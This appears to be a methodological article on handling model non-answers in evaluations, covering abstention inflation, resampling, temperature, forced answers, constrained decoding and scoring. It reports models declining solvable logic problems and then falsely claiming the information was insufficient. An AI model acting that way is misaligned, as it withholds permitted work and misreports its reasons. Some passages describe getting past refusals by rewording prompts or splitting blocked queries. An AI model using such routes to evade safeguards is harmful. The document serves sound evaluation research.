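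A model can make both errors, and the non-answer rate alone doesn't show which one is the problem. Claude 2.1's reply that context was missing would have been right for "How much does she pay?", but it was useless after 50 examples of a simple multiplication. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by adding some questions with the necessary information removed, as Kirichenko and colleagues did. If a model declines 20% of the complete questions and 25% of the incomplete ones, its abstentions depend little on whether the question can be answered, so the experimenter has little reason to read them as signs of missing information. If the rates are 2% and 80%, an abstention on a supposedly complete question is worth checking, because the question may be faulty.

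## How offering an "unknown" option changes the answers

Adding "Unknown" to the permitted answers on a true-or-false test can lower a model's accuracy. Ling and colleagues found that it lowered overall accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on logic problems that all had an answer. They ran ten experiments on the effect, which they call "abstention inflation", and concluded that the option itself causes many abstentions on problems the models can solve. The cause is less certain than the effect, because the problems that the models declined were also harder than average.

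### The same questions with and without the option

Ling and colleagues took 500 problems from each of two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. FLD consists of computer-generated chains of deduction about mostly meaningless properties, while people wrote FOLIO's premises in ordinary English. The correct answer was true for half of the chosen problems and false for the rest, so "Unknown" was never right. They also took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets: ARC (science), MMLU (57 subjects), MedQA (medical licensing) and LogiQA (logical reasoning).

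Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, answered everything with and without "Unknown" as an extra option. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning each time.

| Effect of adding "Unknown" | True/false problems | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in overall accuracy | 19.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Replies choosing "Unknown" | 34.5% | at most 7.4% |

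Abstention was more common on FLD (38.6% to 69.4%, depending on the model) than on FOLIO (15.4% to 22.2%). The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of these models, because Ling and colleagues accessed the models through a partner company whose versions, they note, perform very differently.

The multiple-choice results hardly changed, more likely because of what "Unknown" means than because of how hard the questions were. In logic, "Unknown" is a normal answer when a claim neither follows from the premises nor contradicts them, but on a medical exam it just means giving up. Difficulty alone can't explain the results, because the models rarely chose "Unknown" on LogiQA even though they got only 50.6% to 73.4% of the questions right without that option.

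The prompts also differed. For the logic problems, the instruction changed from "true or false" to "true, false, or undetermined" (or "uncertain" for FOLIO). The multiple-choice prompt gained only the line "E. Unknown".

### Replacing "Unknown" with a random word

Ling and colleagues tested whether the word "Unknown" itself mattered by replacing it. The synonyms "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" made no detectable difference. Even the unrelated words "Triangular" and "Cerulean" worked almost as well, changing the abstention rate by 2.5 points on average and at most 6.2. Lettering the options A, B and C changed the rate by at most 6.3 points, and moving "Unknown" to a different position changed it by at most 4.1.

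Ling and colleagues conclude that models respond to the presence of an extra option and not to its meaning. But their random-word prompts still told the model to decide whether a claim was "true, false, or undetermined" and then pick from True, False and Cerulean. If the model decided a claim was undetermined, Cerulean was the only label that fit. The result shows that models can infer what an arbitrary label stands for. To show that a meaningless option attracts answers, the experimenters would have had to add "Cerulean" to a prompt that offered only true or false.

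### Asking again without the option

Ling and colleagues next returned to the problems that a model had declined. In a follow-up message, they told the model to pay more attention, assured it that the problem could be solved by reasoning, and required it to answer True or False. The models got 66.1% of these problems right, with results from 52.5% to 83.4% depending on the model and dataset. Guessing would give 50%, so the models could solve at least some of the problems they had declined. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, 66% correct means that it knew about 32% of the answers, but a model with moderate confidence in every answer could get the same score.

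Still, 66% is well below the roughly 79% that the models scored on all the logic problems without the "unknown" option. With the option, overall accuracy fell to about 59%, but the models answered only 65.5% of the problems, so they got about 90% of those right. The models therefore tended to decline the problems they were more likely to get wrong.

The 66% may also overstate how accurate the models would have been on the declined problems at the first attempt. Overall accuracy fell by 19.8 points when the models declined 34.5% of the problems. If the option left their other answers unchanged, they got about 57% of the declined problems right before it was offered (19.8/34.5). The improvement could be because the follow-up gave them a second try, with their earlier reasoning in view and an assurance that an answer existed.

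Most of GPT-5.4-nano's abstentions on FLD look justified, although Ling and colleagues treat them as the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty. Their reason is that the model got 61.9% of the problems right without an "unknown" option but declined 69.4% when it had one. When it had to answer the problems it had declined, however, it got 52.5% right, which is statistically no better than guessing. If it had guessed on all of those problems and kept its correct answers on the rest, it would have scored about 58%, not far from 61.9%.

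Ling and colleagues also asked the models why they had declined. A model could reply that the problem was too difficult and it "gave up", or that the information was insufficient to determine any answer. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, but it was false, since every problem had an answer. These replies are poor evidence about why the models declined, because the second explanation closely matches what "Unknown" means as a label in logic, and a model could choose it simply to stay consistent with its earlier reply.

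### Looking for the answer in the reasoning

If the "unknown" option only overrides an answer that the model has already found, that answer should appear in the model's written reasoning. Ling and colleagues had a smaller language model judge whether each piece of reasoning supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The smaller model failed to find the right answer in 34.4% of the reasoning written without the option and 37.0% of the reasoning written with it. This 2.6-point rise is much smaller than the fall in accuracy, which suggests that the reasoning changed less than the final answers did.

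On the declined problems, by contrast, the reasoning pointed to the right answer 40.6% of the time, to the opposite answer 37.4%, and to neither in the rest. A split this even doesn't suggest that the models had usually worked out the answer. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the follow-up experiment instead.

In one of two printed examples from GPT-5.4-nano, an FLD problem, the model wrote a correct five-step proof when it had no "unknown" option. With the option, it noticed that no fact directly stated one of the intermediate steps and answered "Unknown", although it could have derived that step. Two runs can't prove that the option caused the change, but the result is consistent with abstention inflation.

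The FOLIO example is less convincing. The premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone". The claim to be judged is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, and the answer key gives False. That answer follows only if "either ... or" is exclusive, so that a human can't be a phone. When "Uncertain" was an option, the model reasoned that nothing in the premises makes Jack an iPhone and chose it.

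The model showed only that the claim doesn't follow from the premises, which is as compatible with "Uncertain" as with "False". It never argued that the premises rule the claim out, although Ling and colleagues say that its reasoning had reached False and that only the final answer was an abstention. When True and False are the only labels, a model that fails to prove a claim may choose False, and on this problem it would score a point without having proved the claim false.

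Ling and colleagues also examined an open model, Olmo-3-7B, using the logit lens, a method that converts a model's state after each of its processing layers into probabilities for the next token. They compared "UNKNOWN" with the two definite labels at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Offering "UNKNOWN" as an option raised its relative log-probability sharply only in the last eight of 33 layers. At the final layer, the rise was 11.7 in the instruction-tuned version (trained on examples of instructions and replies), 5.4 in the base model, and 0.6 in a version trained with reinforcement learning.

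This suggests that instruction tuning strengthens the tendency to choose "UNKNOWN". It doesn't show that the late layers override an answer, because the experimenters never looked for True or False in earlier layers. Some rise was also to be expected, since the prompt told the model when to choose "UNKNOWN". In the instruction-tuned version, the problems affected by abstention inflation differed by only 1.0 on the same scale from those it got wrong without the option. That similarity fits a lack of knowledge at least as well as an override.

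### How much abstention is justified

Abstention rose with the number of steps in the shortest proof, as expected if models decline when they are less likely to succeed. But it could exceed 20% even on problems of one to three steps, so proof length doesn't fully explain it. The repeated abstentions described earlier rule out chance in sampling as the main cause, but a model that couldn't solve a problem would also decline it repeatedly.

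The models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time when it was the right answer and 34.5% of the time when it was wrong, so they did distinguish between the two kinds of problem. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, about 71% of the "Unknown" replies would be correct.

Some abstentions may also be marked wrong only because the answer key is wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) asked two reviewers with training in logic to check FOLIO's validation set. They corrected 8.4% of the True, False and Unknown labels and found ambiguous wording in 17.8% of the entries. Ling and colleagues must have drawn most of their FOLIO problems from other parts of the dataset, where the error rates may differ.

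Larger models seem less prone to unnecessary abstention, though they still do it sometimes. In Google's Gemma family, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and unnecessary abstention at the two smaller sizes, by roughly equal amounts on FLD. At the two larger sizes, tuning still improved accuracy but had little effect on abstention.

Yet two much more capable models often chose "Unknown" in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). On FOLIO problems whose correct answer was True or False, GPT-5.2 chose it 41.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 72.6%, although the prompt told them to use that label only when the premises left both possibilities open. The prompt also presented the problems in formal notation and didn't let the models write out their reasoning, so the rates could be lower in an ordinary test. Huang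 and colleagues didn't test the models without the "Unknown" option, so their results don't show how many of the abstentions it caused.

One program reduced wrong abstentions without banning abstention by asking the model about both a claim and its negation. If the model can't decide about the claim but calls the negation False, for example, the program can record the claim as True. It also asks the model to reconsider "Unknown" replies, and if both statements remain undecided, it asks separately whether the premises prove each one. For Claude, this lowered the rate of wrong abstentions from 72.6% to 53.3% and raised overall accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0%, but it used nearly five requests per problem. The number of undetermined problems that received a definite answer also rose from 13 to 21.

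### When models grade other answers

An extra option doesn't always attract abstentions. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, studied models that look at a question, an image and an answer, and then score the answer from 1 to 10. They damaged some of the inputs and let three of these judges reply "N/A" if an answer was impossible to assess. The table shows how often each judge did so:

| Input | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
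|---|---|---|---|
| Image blacked out | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Question removed | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Both | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Harmless changes only | 0.0% | at most 0.5% | at most 0.5% |

Across the three kinds of incomplete input, GPT-5 mini and Qwen declined about half the time. They almost never declined an input they could properly judge, so the option caused little or no inflation. However, the judges usually scored answers about an image they couldn't see instead of declining.

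Allowing "N/A" also made GPT-5 mini appear less sensitive to missing information. When it had to score every input, it lowered its scores for inputs with missing parts by 22% of the possible amount. When it could answer "N/A", the reduction was only 15%, because the calculation left out the inputs it had marked "N/A" as impossible to judge.

Models used the option even less when grading medical answers. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine models marked answers as correct, incorrect or "abstain". The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the models each abstained on at most 0.51% of 19,000 answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. The other two, both small models, abstained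 on 4.2% and 6.4% of answers and agreed with the physicians least.

Philipp and colleagues point out that the comparison is inexact because the physician figures are medians of individual rates, while each model has a single overall rate. The instructions may also have discouraged the models from abstaining, because the prompt cast the model as a medical expert and then allowed it to abstain only if it lacked medical expertise.

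The number of options alone clearly doesn't determine how often a model abstains. GPT-5.4 Nano was tested in both studies, each time with two definite labels and a way to decline. It declined on 69.4% of Ling and colleagues' FLD problems but in only 0.51% of the clinical answers. The tasks differed, and the model versions may have too, so the wording can't explain the whole difference.

Models can also abstain too rarely when they answer medical questions themselves. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed important details from multiple-choice questions and added an option to abstain. The model abstained on only 13% of the questions where people judged that it should, and 71% of its abstentions were appropriate. These percentages are rough estimates, since they fit a sample of just 49 questions, with five appropriate abstentions out of seven. Even so, they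 suggest that a low abstention rate on a multiple-choice test may not mean the model knows the answers.

### Choosing the wording

If every question has an answer and the aim is to measure how many a model can find, the prompt should leave out "Unknown" as a label. The instruction has to match the labels, because "Decide whether the claim is true, false, or undetermined" invites abstentions even if "Unknown" isn't listed. Telling the model that each question has exactly one correct answer gives it a reason to keep looking. It also gives away information, so the scores aren't comparable with those from a test where some claims are undetermined.

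If some questions have no answer, the "unknown" option has to stay, and the prompt should define it. "Choose Unknown only if the premises neither prove the claim nor rule it out" is clearer than "Unknown" alone, although Huang and colleagues found that a similar instruction doesn't prevent every mistake. The test should report abstention separately for questions with and without an answer. Ling and colleagues recommend extended reasoning to reduce unnecessary abstention, but results from AbstentionBench suggest that training models to reason can also reduce justified abstention.

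Answers also depend on where the prompt gives permission to decline. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a test of eleven models on multiple-choice questions with the right answer removed. When only the instruction allowed them to choose none of the options, the models still picked a wrong answer between 12% and 97.5% of the time, and the rates changed when "none" appeared in the list. A published score should therefore come with the full prompt, including any stated penalty for wrong answers, since a penalty is another reason to decline.

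An experimenter who is unsure whether to offer an "unknown" option can ask a sample of true-or-false questions with and without it, in separate conversations. The experimenter can then take the questions that the model declined when it had the option and check how accurately it answered them without the option. If that accuracy is close to 50%, the model mostly declined questions on which it would have been guessing. If it is close to the model's usual accuracy, the option led the model to decline questions that it could have answered.

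## Resampling until an answer appears

The simplest way to handle a non-answer is to send the same prompt again. Resampling is easy to automate and doesn't change the question's wording, so it can seem the least intrusive way to get an answer. For a single question, simple probability predicts what resampling returns. However, the answers it collects can differ from those the model would give if it had to answer every time, and on many questions a second attempt also produces a non-answer.

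### The procedure and what it returns

The experimenter chooses a retry cap K, the largest number of attempts per question, and follows these steps:

1. Send the prompt in a new conversation.
2. Label the reply as an answer or a non-answer.
3. If it is an answer, record it and go to the next question.
4. If it is a non-answer and there have been fewer than K attempts, return to step 1.
5. Otherwise, leave the question unanswered.

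Resampling until an answer appears is a form of rejection sampling, which *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes as repeatedly drawing outputs from a model and discarding those that break a constraint. Here the constraint is that the reply contains a usable answer.

For one question, let r be the probability that a reply is a non-answer and p(y) the probability that it gives the answer y. The procedure records y on attempt k if the first k − 1 replies are non-answers and the next one is y, which has probability r^(k−1) · p(y). Adding this up over all K attempts gives

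p(y) · (1 + r + … + r^(K−1)) = p(y) · (1 − r^K)/(1 − r).

Suppose a model is asked a question up to K times, stopping at the first answer, and that on each independent attempt it declines with probability r and gives answer y with probability p(y). The question gets an answer with probability 1 − r^K and stays unanswered with probability r^K. Dividing the probability of recording y by 1 − r^K gives p(y)/(1 − r), the probability of y among recorded answers, which does not depend on K. Without a cap, the average number of attempts is 1/(1 − r).

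Suppose a model answers A 45% of the time, answers B 15% of the time and declines the other 40%. Resampling until it answers returns A with probability 0.45/0.60 = 75% and B with probability 25%, so A remains three times as likely as B. This takes 1.67 attempts on average, and the model declines five times in a row about 1% of the time.

The cost rises steeply when a model declines most of the time:

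| Chance of a non-answer | Average attempts without a cap | Unanswered after five attempts | Attempts needed for a 99% chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.001% | 2 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 1% | 6 |
| 80% | 5 | 33% | 21 |
| 95% | 20 | 77% | 90 |

Each attempt starts a new conversation, so earlier declines have no effect on later replies. On any one question, an answer given on the fourth attempt is as likely to be right as one given on the first. Across a whole test, late answers may still be less accurate, because questions that need more attempts may be harder.

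### What experimenters do at the cap

Some questions will still have no answer after the last attempt. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes resampling badly formatted replies up to ten times and then reporting how many scenarios produced a valid one. For example, "(98/101)" beside a result means that three scenarios never produced a valid reply. This short note shows readers how much is missing.

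Substituting an older answer is riskier, because an agent that has given no answer then looks in the data like one whose estimate hasn't changed. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues, 2026), panels of 50 model-run agents estimated a time of day over many rounds, with each agent shown some of the others' estimates. If an agent's request kept failing, Hirota and colleagues carried its last valid estimate forward. They marked these substitutes and left them out of the agent's own averages, but other agents still received them as input in the next round. Including all the substitutes in the averages didn't change the main classifications.

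### Volunteered answers and forced answers

The formula describes the answers a model gives when it can decline. An experimenter may instead want to know how the model would answer if it could not decline. These answers can differ if the model's reasoning varies between attempts.

A trace is the text of a model's reasoning. Suppose half of a model's traces on a question are clear and always lead to answer A. The other half are unclear and lead to a decline 80% of the time, to A 10% of the time and to B 10% of the time. Over many requests, the model answers A 55% of the time, answers B 5% of the time and declines 40% of the time.

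Resampling returns A with probability 0.55/0.60, or about 92%. If every trace had to end in an answer, and the unclear ones split evenly between A and B as before, the share of A would be 50% + 25% = 75%. The gap arises because resampling discards most of the unclear traces:

| Method | Answers from clear traces | Answers from unclear traces | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 83% | 17% | 92% |
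| Every trace answers | 50% | 50% | 75% |

Suppose a given trace leads to an answer with probability s, and that answer is A with probability q. Resampling gives A a share equal to the average of s·q divided by the average of s, while forcing an answer from every trace gives A a share equal to the average of q. The difference between the two shares is the covariance of s and q divided by the average of s, which here is 0.10/0.60, or about 17 percentage points. The difference is zero if the traces that tend to decline would favour the same answers as the rest.

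The replies alone can't show which case applies. The same counts would come from a model whose traces were all alike, each leading to A 55% of the time, to B 5% of the time and to a decline 40% of the time. Forcing that model to answer would give A 92% of the time.

The clear traces are not necessarily the better ones. In the numerical question from the first section, where the answer key gives 14, a trace that includes only the simple rule will lead to an answer, while a trace that includes other rules that fit the examples may lead to a decline. Resampling then favours traces that omit the ambiguity. This does no harm when the key is based on the simple rule, but if a question lacked essential information, resampling would select the traces that didn't identify the problem.

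There is good evidence that a reasoning trace can determine whether a model declines, although this evidence comes from harmful requests. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five traces per prompt and five replies from each trace, then scored each reply's compliance from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores varied much less among replies from the same trace than among replies to the same prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation among replies from the same trace averaged only 0.003.

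Small differences early in a reasoning trace could change whether a model complied. On one request about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed the first sentence of a small model's reasoning and let it continue 15 times. The average compliance score was 0.98 when the trace began with the model trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and 0 when it began with someone asking the model how to commit it.

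These results support only half of the example, because they concern refusals and don't show whether traces that end in an answer tend to reach a particular one. Ling and colleagues found that models tended to decline the logic problems they were more likely to get wrong, but this pattern across problems may not hold across traces on a single problem.

### A benchmark that resamples

The distinction matters for *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026), which relies on retries and tests whether models can produce random values with the right frequencies. One of its 448 problems asks for a random draw from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 18. The researchers sent each problem 100 times at temperature 1 and used a two-sample statistical test to compare the replies with 10,000 true draws. A model's main score is the share of problems on which the test found no clear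 difference.

Abaskohi and colleagues discarded failed replies and retried up to five times. Failures included malformed output, empty replies, refusals and values outside the permitted range. They state that because only valid samples enter the calculation, "retries do not bias the distributional metrics".

The statement is true if the aim is to measure the distribution of answers among valid replies, since resampling returns that distribution. It is also true if the aim is to measure what the model would answer with no failed attempts, provided that whether an attempt fails is unrelated to the value the model would have given.

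Out-of-range values break that second condition, because the value itself causes the failure. Suppose a model asked to simulate a die gives each number from 1 to 6 on 10% of attempts and 7 on the other 40%. After resampling, its valid replies match a fair die exactly, and only the retry rate shows a problem. It is unclear how often this happened in the benchmark. Abaskohi and colleagues list out-of-range values as failures in an appendix, but elsewhere they attribute some models' worse scores to such values, so some of the values evidently stayed in the data.

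The question hardly matters for most models, because they rarely needed a retry. This table gives the share of calls that needed at least one retry, for some of the 20 models. The real-world problems describe processes such as network delays or programs competing for the same resource.

| Model | Text and code problems | Real-world problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.9% | 29.9% |
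| Ministral-3B | 1.1% | 26.7% |
| Mercury-2 | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A third group of problems, which asked for a random ordering of a short list, needed almost no retries. The small models failed mostly on the real-world problems. On text and code, two capable models had the highest retry rates, which Abaskohi and colleagues attribute to quirks in how those models follow the format.

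The models needed more attempts than they would have if every attempt had the same chance of failing, which shows that failures were concentrated on certain problems. With equal chances, Llama-3.2-1B's 68.6% failure rate on the real-world problems would imply 1/(1 − 0.686), or 3.2, attempts per valid sample, but it needed 4.3. On text and code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have needed 1.12 attempts but needed 1.41. The Claude calls that had to be retried took nearly four extra attempts on average, compared with about 1.1 if the chances had been equal.

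The retry cap can also introduce bias. When a model used up its retries, Abaskohi and colleagues skipped that run. Llama-3.2-1B has the best real-world score of any model, 59.09%, despite its retry rate. With 30 real-world problems, the only fraction that gives this score is 13/22, so eight problems seem to have dropped out, probably because they had too few valid replies. Counting those eight as failures would lower the score to 43%, which is still the highest.

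Skipped runs may raise a model's score on the remaining problems too, because a statistical test detects fewer differences in a smaller sample. Across the whole benchmark, Llama-3.2-1B passed 8% of problems with 100 samples and 24% with 20. If a problem lost most of its runs at the cap, it became easier to pass.

### Whether another attempt helps

The table of attempts and costs assumes that the experimenter knows r for the specific question. Repeated requests to the same model show that using its average rate instead can be badly misleading.

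Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four models to deflect a claim with a rhetorical fallacy, such as attacking the person who made it. This isn't a numerical task, and the non-answers are refusals, but the design is useful because Kanke sent each of 1,200 prompts to each model five times at temperature 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused. The other two refused about half of all requests, usually the same ones each time:

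| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 52.8% | 47.3% |
| Prompts refused all five times | 48.4% | 39.6% |
| The same, if every prompt had the average chance | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| First refusals followed by an answer within four more attempts | 8% | 16% |
| The same, if every prompt had the average chance | 92% | 95% |

The first two rows are Kanke's figures, and the rest follow from them. GPT-5.5 answered all five times on 44.1% of the prompts, so it answered on some attempts but not others for only 7.5%. Applying r^K to the average rate gives an estimate that about 4% of the prompts would remain unanswered with a cap of five attempts, but the true share is almost half.

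Abstentions can be persistent too, as Ling and colleagues found when they resent logic problems that a model had wrongly labelled "Unknown".

Resampling does not always produce an answer. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) reports a test of models that sort search results by relevance. One model refused some queries and refused each of them again on all four retries. For another, Gemini Decision 1, Google blocked 409 of 6,003 queries (6.8%) before they reached the model.

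Changing the request did get past some of those blocks. The experimenters split each blocked query into separate questions, one for each search result, and placed any results that were still blocked at the bottom of the ranking. This raised the average ranking score from 0.497, with blocked queries counted as zero, to 0.530. But keeping the original search order for the blocked queries would have given 0.527, so the extra requests added little.

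A few repeats on a pilot sample will show whether resampling is worthwhile. If the model declines most of the same questions again on the next two or three attempts, raising the cap on attempts will mainly produce more declines. The experimenter should also save every reply, including the discarded ones, because the number of declines before an answer helps estimate how often the model declines that question.

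### Why temperature 0 defeats resampling

Resampling works only if replies vary, and temperature 0 removes most of the variation. If a model at temperature 1 opens its reply with a declining token 60% of the time and an answering token 40% of the time, getting an answer takes 2.5 attempts on average. At temperature 0, the same model declines every time. The effective r for each question at temperature 0 is therefore close to either 0 or 1.

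The batch-dependent rounding described in the first section still causes a little variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities near 0 or 1 varied negligibly across several kinds of hardware and batch sizes, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied substantially. At temperature 0, though, even these larger shifts change which token is chosen only when the top two are nearly tied. Setting a random seed doesn't remove this variation, because a seed controls the random draw and not the batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

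An answer obtained this way depends on which other requests shared the batch. Its probability is no longer p(y)/(1 − r), and the experimenter has no simple way to calculate it.

Larsen ran harmful prompts with five seeds at each temperature, and a judge model labelled each reply as refuse, partly comply or comply. At temperature 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 1 the range was 12.6% to 23.6%, so more than three quarters of the prompts still got the same label all five times. The figures for temperature 0 are probably too high, because the judge sometimes labelled equivalent replies differently.

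An experimenter might set the temperature to 0 for the first attempt and raise it only for retries. This produces more answers but mixes two procedures, because questions answered on the first attempt get the model's most likely reply, while those it first declined get a randomly sampled one. Using the same temperature for every attempt avoids this.

### Other ways of forcing an answer

*A stricter instruction* tells the model that it must answer. Pan and colleagues do this in a second pass, where they ask every declined question again, using a simpler prompt that requires an answer. To check that the wording didn't distort accuracy, they compared the two prompts on questions that the model had answered under both. The two answers were either both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time.

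That check is reassuring about the questions that models answer readily, but it can't cover those they answer only under the stricter prompt, which matter most here. It also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so answers to numerical questions could differ more than the figure suggests.

Rewording a prompt can work where repeating it fails, but the model is then answering a different prompt. In Kanke's test, GPT-5.5 refused every request that named a fallacy and began "I'm running a political campaign". It refused none when the prompt cast it as a debate coach helping students to recognise manipulation, but in about 99% of the replies it wrote as a coach, it named the fallacy it was using.

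*Starting the reply* for the model, where the provider still allows it, prevents the model from opening with a phrase such as "I cannot". It can also prevent the model from reasoning before it answers, which can sharply reduce accuracy. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. The prompt included ten worked examples and asked for "just the number", and the reply already began with "Answer:". The model got 45% of the problems right, compared with 90.6% when it could reason first.

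Greenblatt was studying calculation without written reasoning, so the model hadn't declined these problems. The prompt also forbade reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that instruction from that of starting the reply for the model. Still, when the model had to answer at once, it failed about half of the problems it could otherwise solve. A wrong answer forced this way may mean only that the model lacked the space to work out the problem.

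Some of the lost accuracy can be recovered without any reasoning. Stating the problem five times instead of once raised accuracy from 45% to 51%, and so did adding a count from 1 to 300 before the answer. But on a separate set of generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%.

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format. As *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes, the program sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero at each step and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. If the reply is a single token, with A at 45%, B at 15% and a decline at 40%, this gives A 75% and B 25%, the same as resampling.

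The two methods can disagree on longer answers because the program checks each token without accounting for what usually follows it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that matching the model's own distribution over valid replies would require weighting each token by the chance that it leads to a valid ending. Suppose the permitted labels are "True" and "Not true", and each word is one token. The model starts with "True" 30% of the time and "Not" 70% of the time. After "Not", it continues with "true" 10% of the time and "enough information" 90% of the time.

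| Reply | Unrestricted | Resampling | Restricted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30% | 81% | 30% |
| Not true | 7% | 19% | 70% |
| Not enough information | 63% | – | – |

Resampling discards the abstentions and leaves "True" well ahead. Under the restriction, every reply that begins with "Not" has to end in "true", so the abstentions become "Not true". *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains that restriction divides the probability of each valid reply by the product of the Z values along its path. It therefore changes the result most where the valid tokens had little probability. Here Z is 0.1 after "Not", which multiplies the 7% probability of "Not true" by ten. A model that is about to decline often gives the valid tokens little probability.

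Nguyen and colleagues prove that restriction can't lower the probability of the correct answer as long as the format permits that answer and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. In this example, if "True" is correct, its probability stays at 30%, and if "Not true" is correct, its probability rises from 7% to 70%. But the proof compares restriction with unrestricted replies and counts every non-answer as wrong, so it doesn't show that restriction does as well as resampling, which would have returned "True" 81% of the time.

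Restriction does help when it applies only after the reasoning. In one of their experiments, six Qwen models reasoned freely about a puzzle involving the last letters of names. A second model then extracted the answer, with and without restrictions on which tokens it could output. For the same reasoning, restriction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. The experiment covered invalid answers in general and didn't examine abstentions separately.

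Restricting only the final label also produces an answer from every trace. In the earlier example with clear and unclear traces, it would return A 75% of the time, compared with 92% for resampling. An experimenter who uses this method should choose labels that don't begin the same way as a common phrase for declining, so "False" is safer than "Not true".

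## What dropping, failing or resampling non-answers does to a score

How an experimenter treats non-answers can change a score by far more than most differences between models. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 60 easy and 40 hard. A model answers every easy question and gets 90% of them right. It declines 75% of the hard questions and gets half of the rest right.

On an average run, the model gets 54 easy questions right and 6 wrong. It answers 10 of the hard ones, 5 of them correctly, and declines the other 30. The score depends on what the experimenter does next:

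| Treatment of non-answers | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 59/100 = 59% | How often a single request brings a right answer |
| Drop them | 59/70 = 84% | How often the model is right when it chooses to answer |
| Make up to five attempts, then count as wrong | 69/100 = 69% | How often someone who asks up to five times, and stops at the first answer, gets a right one |
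| Resample without a limit | 74/100 = 74% | How often the model is right once it has answered every question |

The resampling formula gives a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24%, that a hard question is still unanswered after five attempts. The model therefore answers about 30.5 of the 40 hard questions and gets half of those right.

All four scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. The 59% suits someone who will ask each question once. If a human expert handles the questions the model declines, the 84% is more relevant, as is the 30% share of questions the expert will get.

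The 84% is so high because dropping non-answers makes the test easier. Easy questions make up 60% of the test but 86% of the questions the model answered. If the model declined every hard question, its score after dropping non-answers would be 90%.

The two resampling scores assume that the model is equally likely to decline each hard question, and one run isn't enough to test this. If the model instead always declines the same 30 hard questions and always answers the other 10, one run looks the same, but resampling leaves the score at 59% however many attempts the experimenter makes. The repeated requests described in the previous section suggest that real models are often closer to the second case.

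### When it is safe to drop non-answers

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines which values are missing. Data are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the questions or the answers, as when a server fails on a random tenth of requests. The remaining answers are then a random sample of the whole test, so dropping the unanswered questions makes the score less precise but doesn't bias it.

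Data are *missing at random*, a confusing name, if the gaps depend only on things the experimenter has recorded, such as the type of question. The 100-question test fits this description. The model declines only hard questions, but among those, whether it declines has nothing to do with whether it would have been right. Dropping the non-answers is no longer safe, though the experimenter can correct for them by scoring each type separately and weighting it by its share of the test:

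0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 50% = 74%.

This matches the result of unlimited resampling without any extra requests. It is less precise, however, because the 50% comes from only ten answers.

Data are *missing not at random* if the gaps depend on the missing answers themselves, even among questions of the same type. Suppose the model tends to decline when it is about to be wrong, and would have got only 6 of the 30 declined questions right. It would score 65% if it answered every question, but the weighted calculation would still give 74%, and we couldn't detect the error from the replies. This is a realistic worry, given Ling and colleagues' results on logic problems.

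When each question is asked several times, the order of averaging matters too. Suppose the model receives each of the 100 questions ten times. Pooling all the answers gives 84% again, because most of them come from easy questions. Averaging within each question first, and then across questions, gives about 75%, because a hard question with two answers counts as much as an easy one with ten. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values, also summarises replies within each question. It asked each question at least 30 times and reduced the replies to one proportion per model and question, because repeated replies to one question are not independent. This method also limits the distortion from uneven non-answers.

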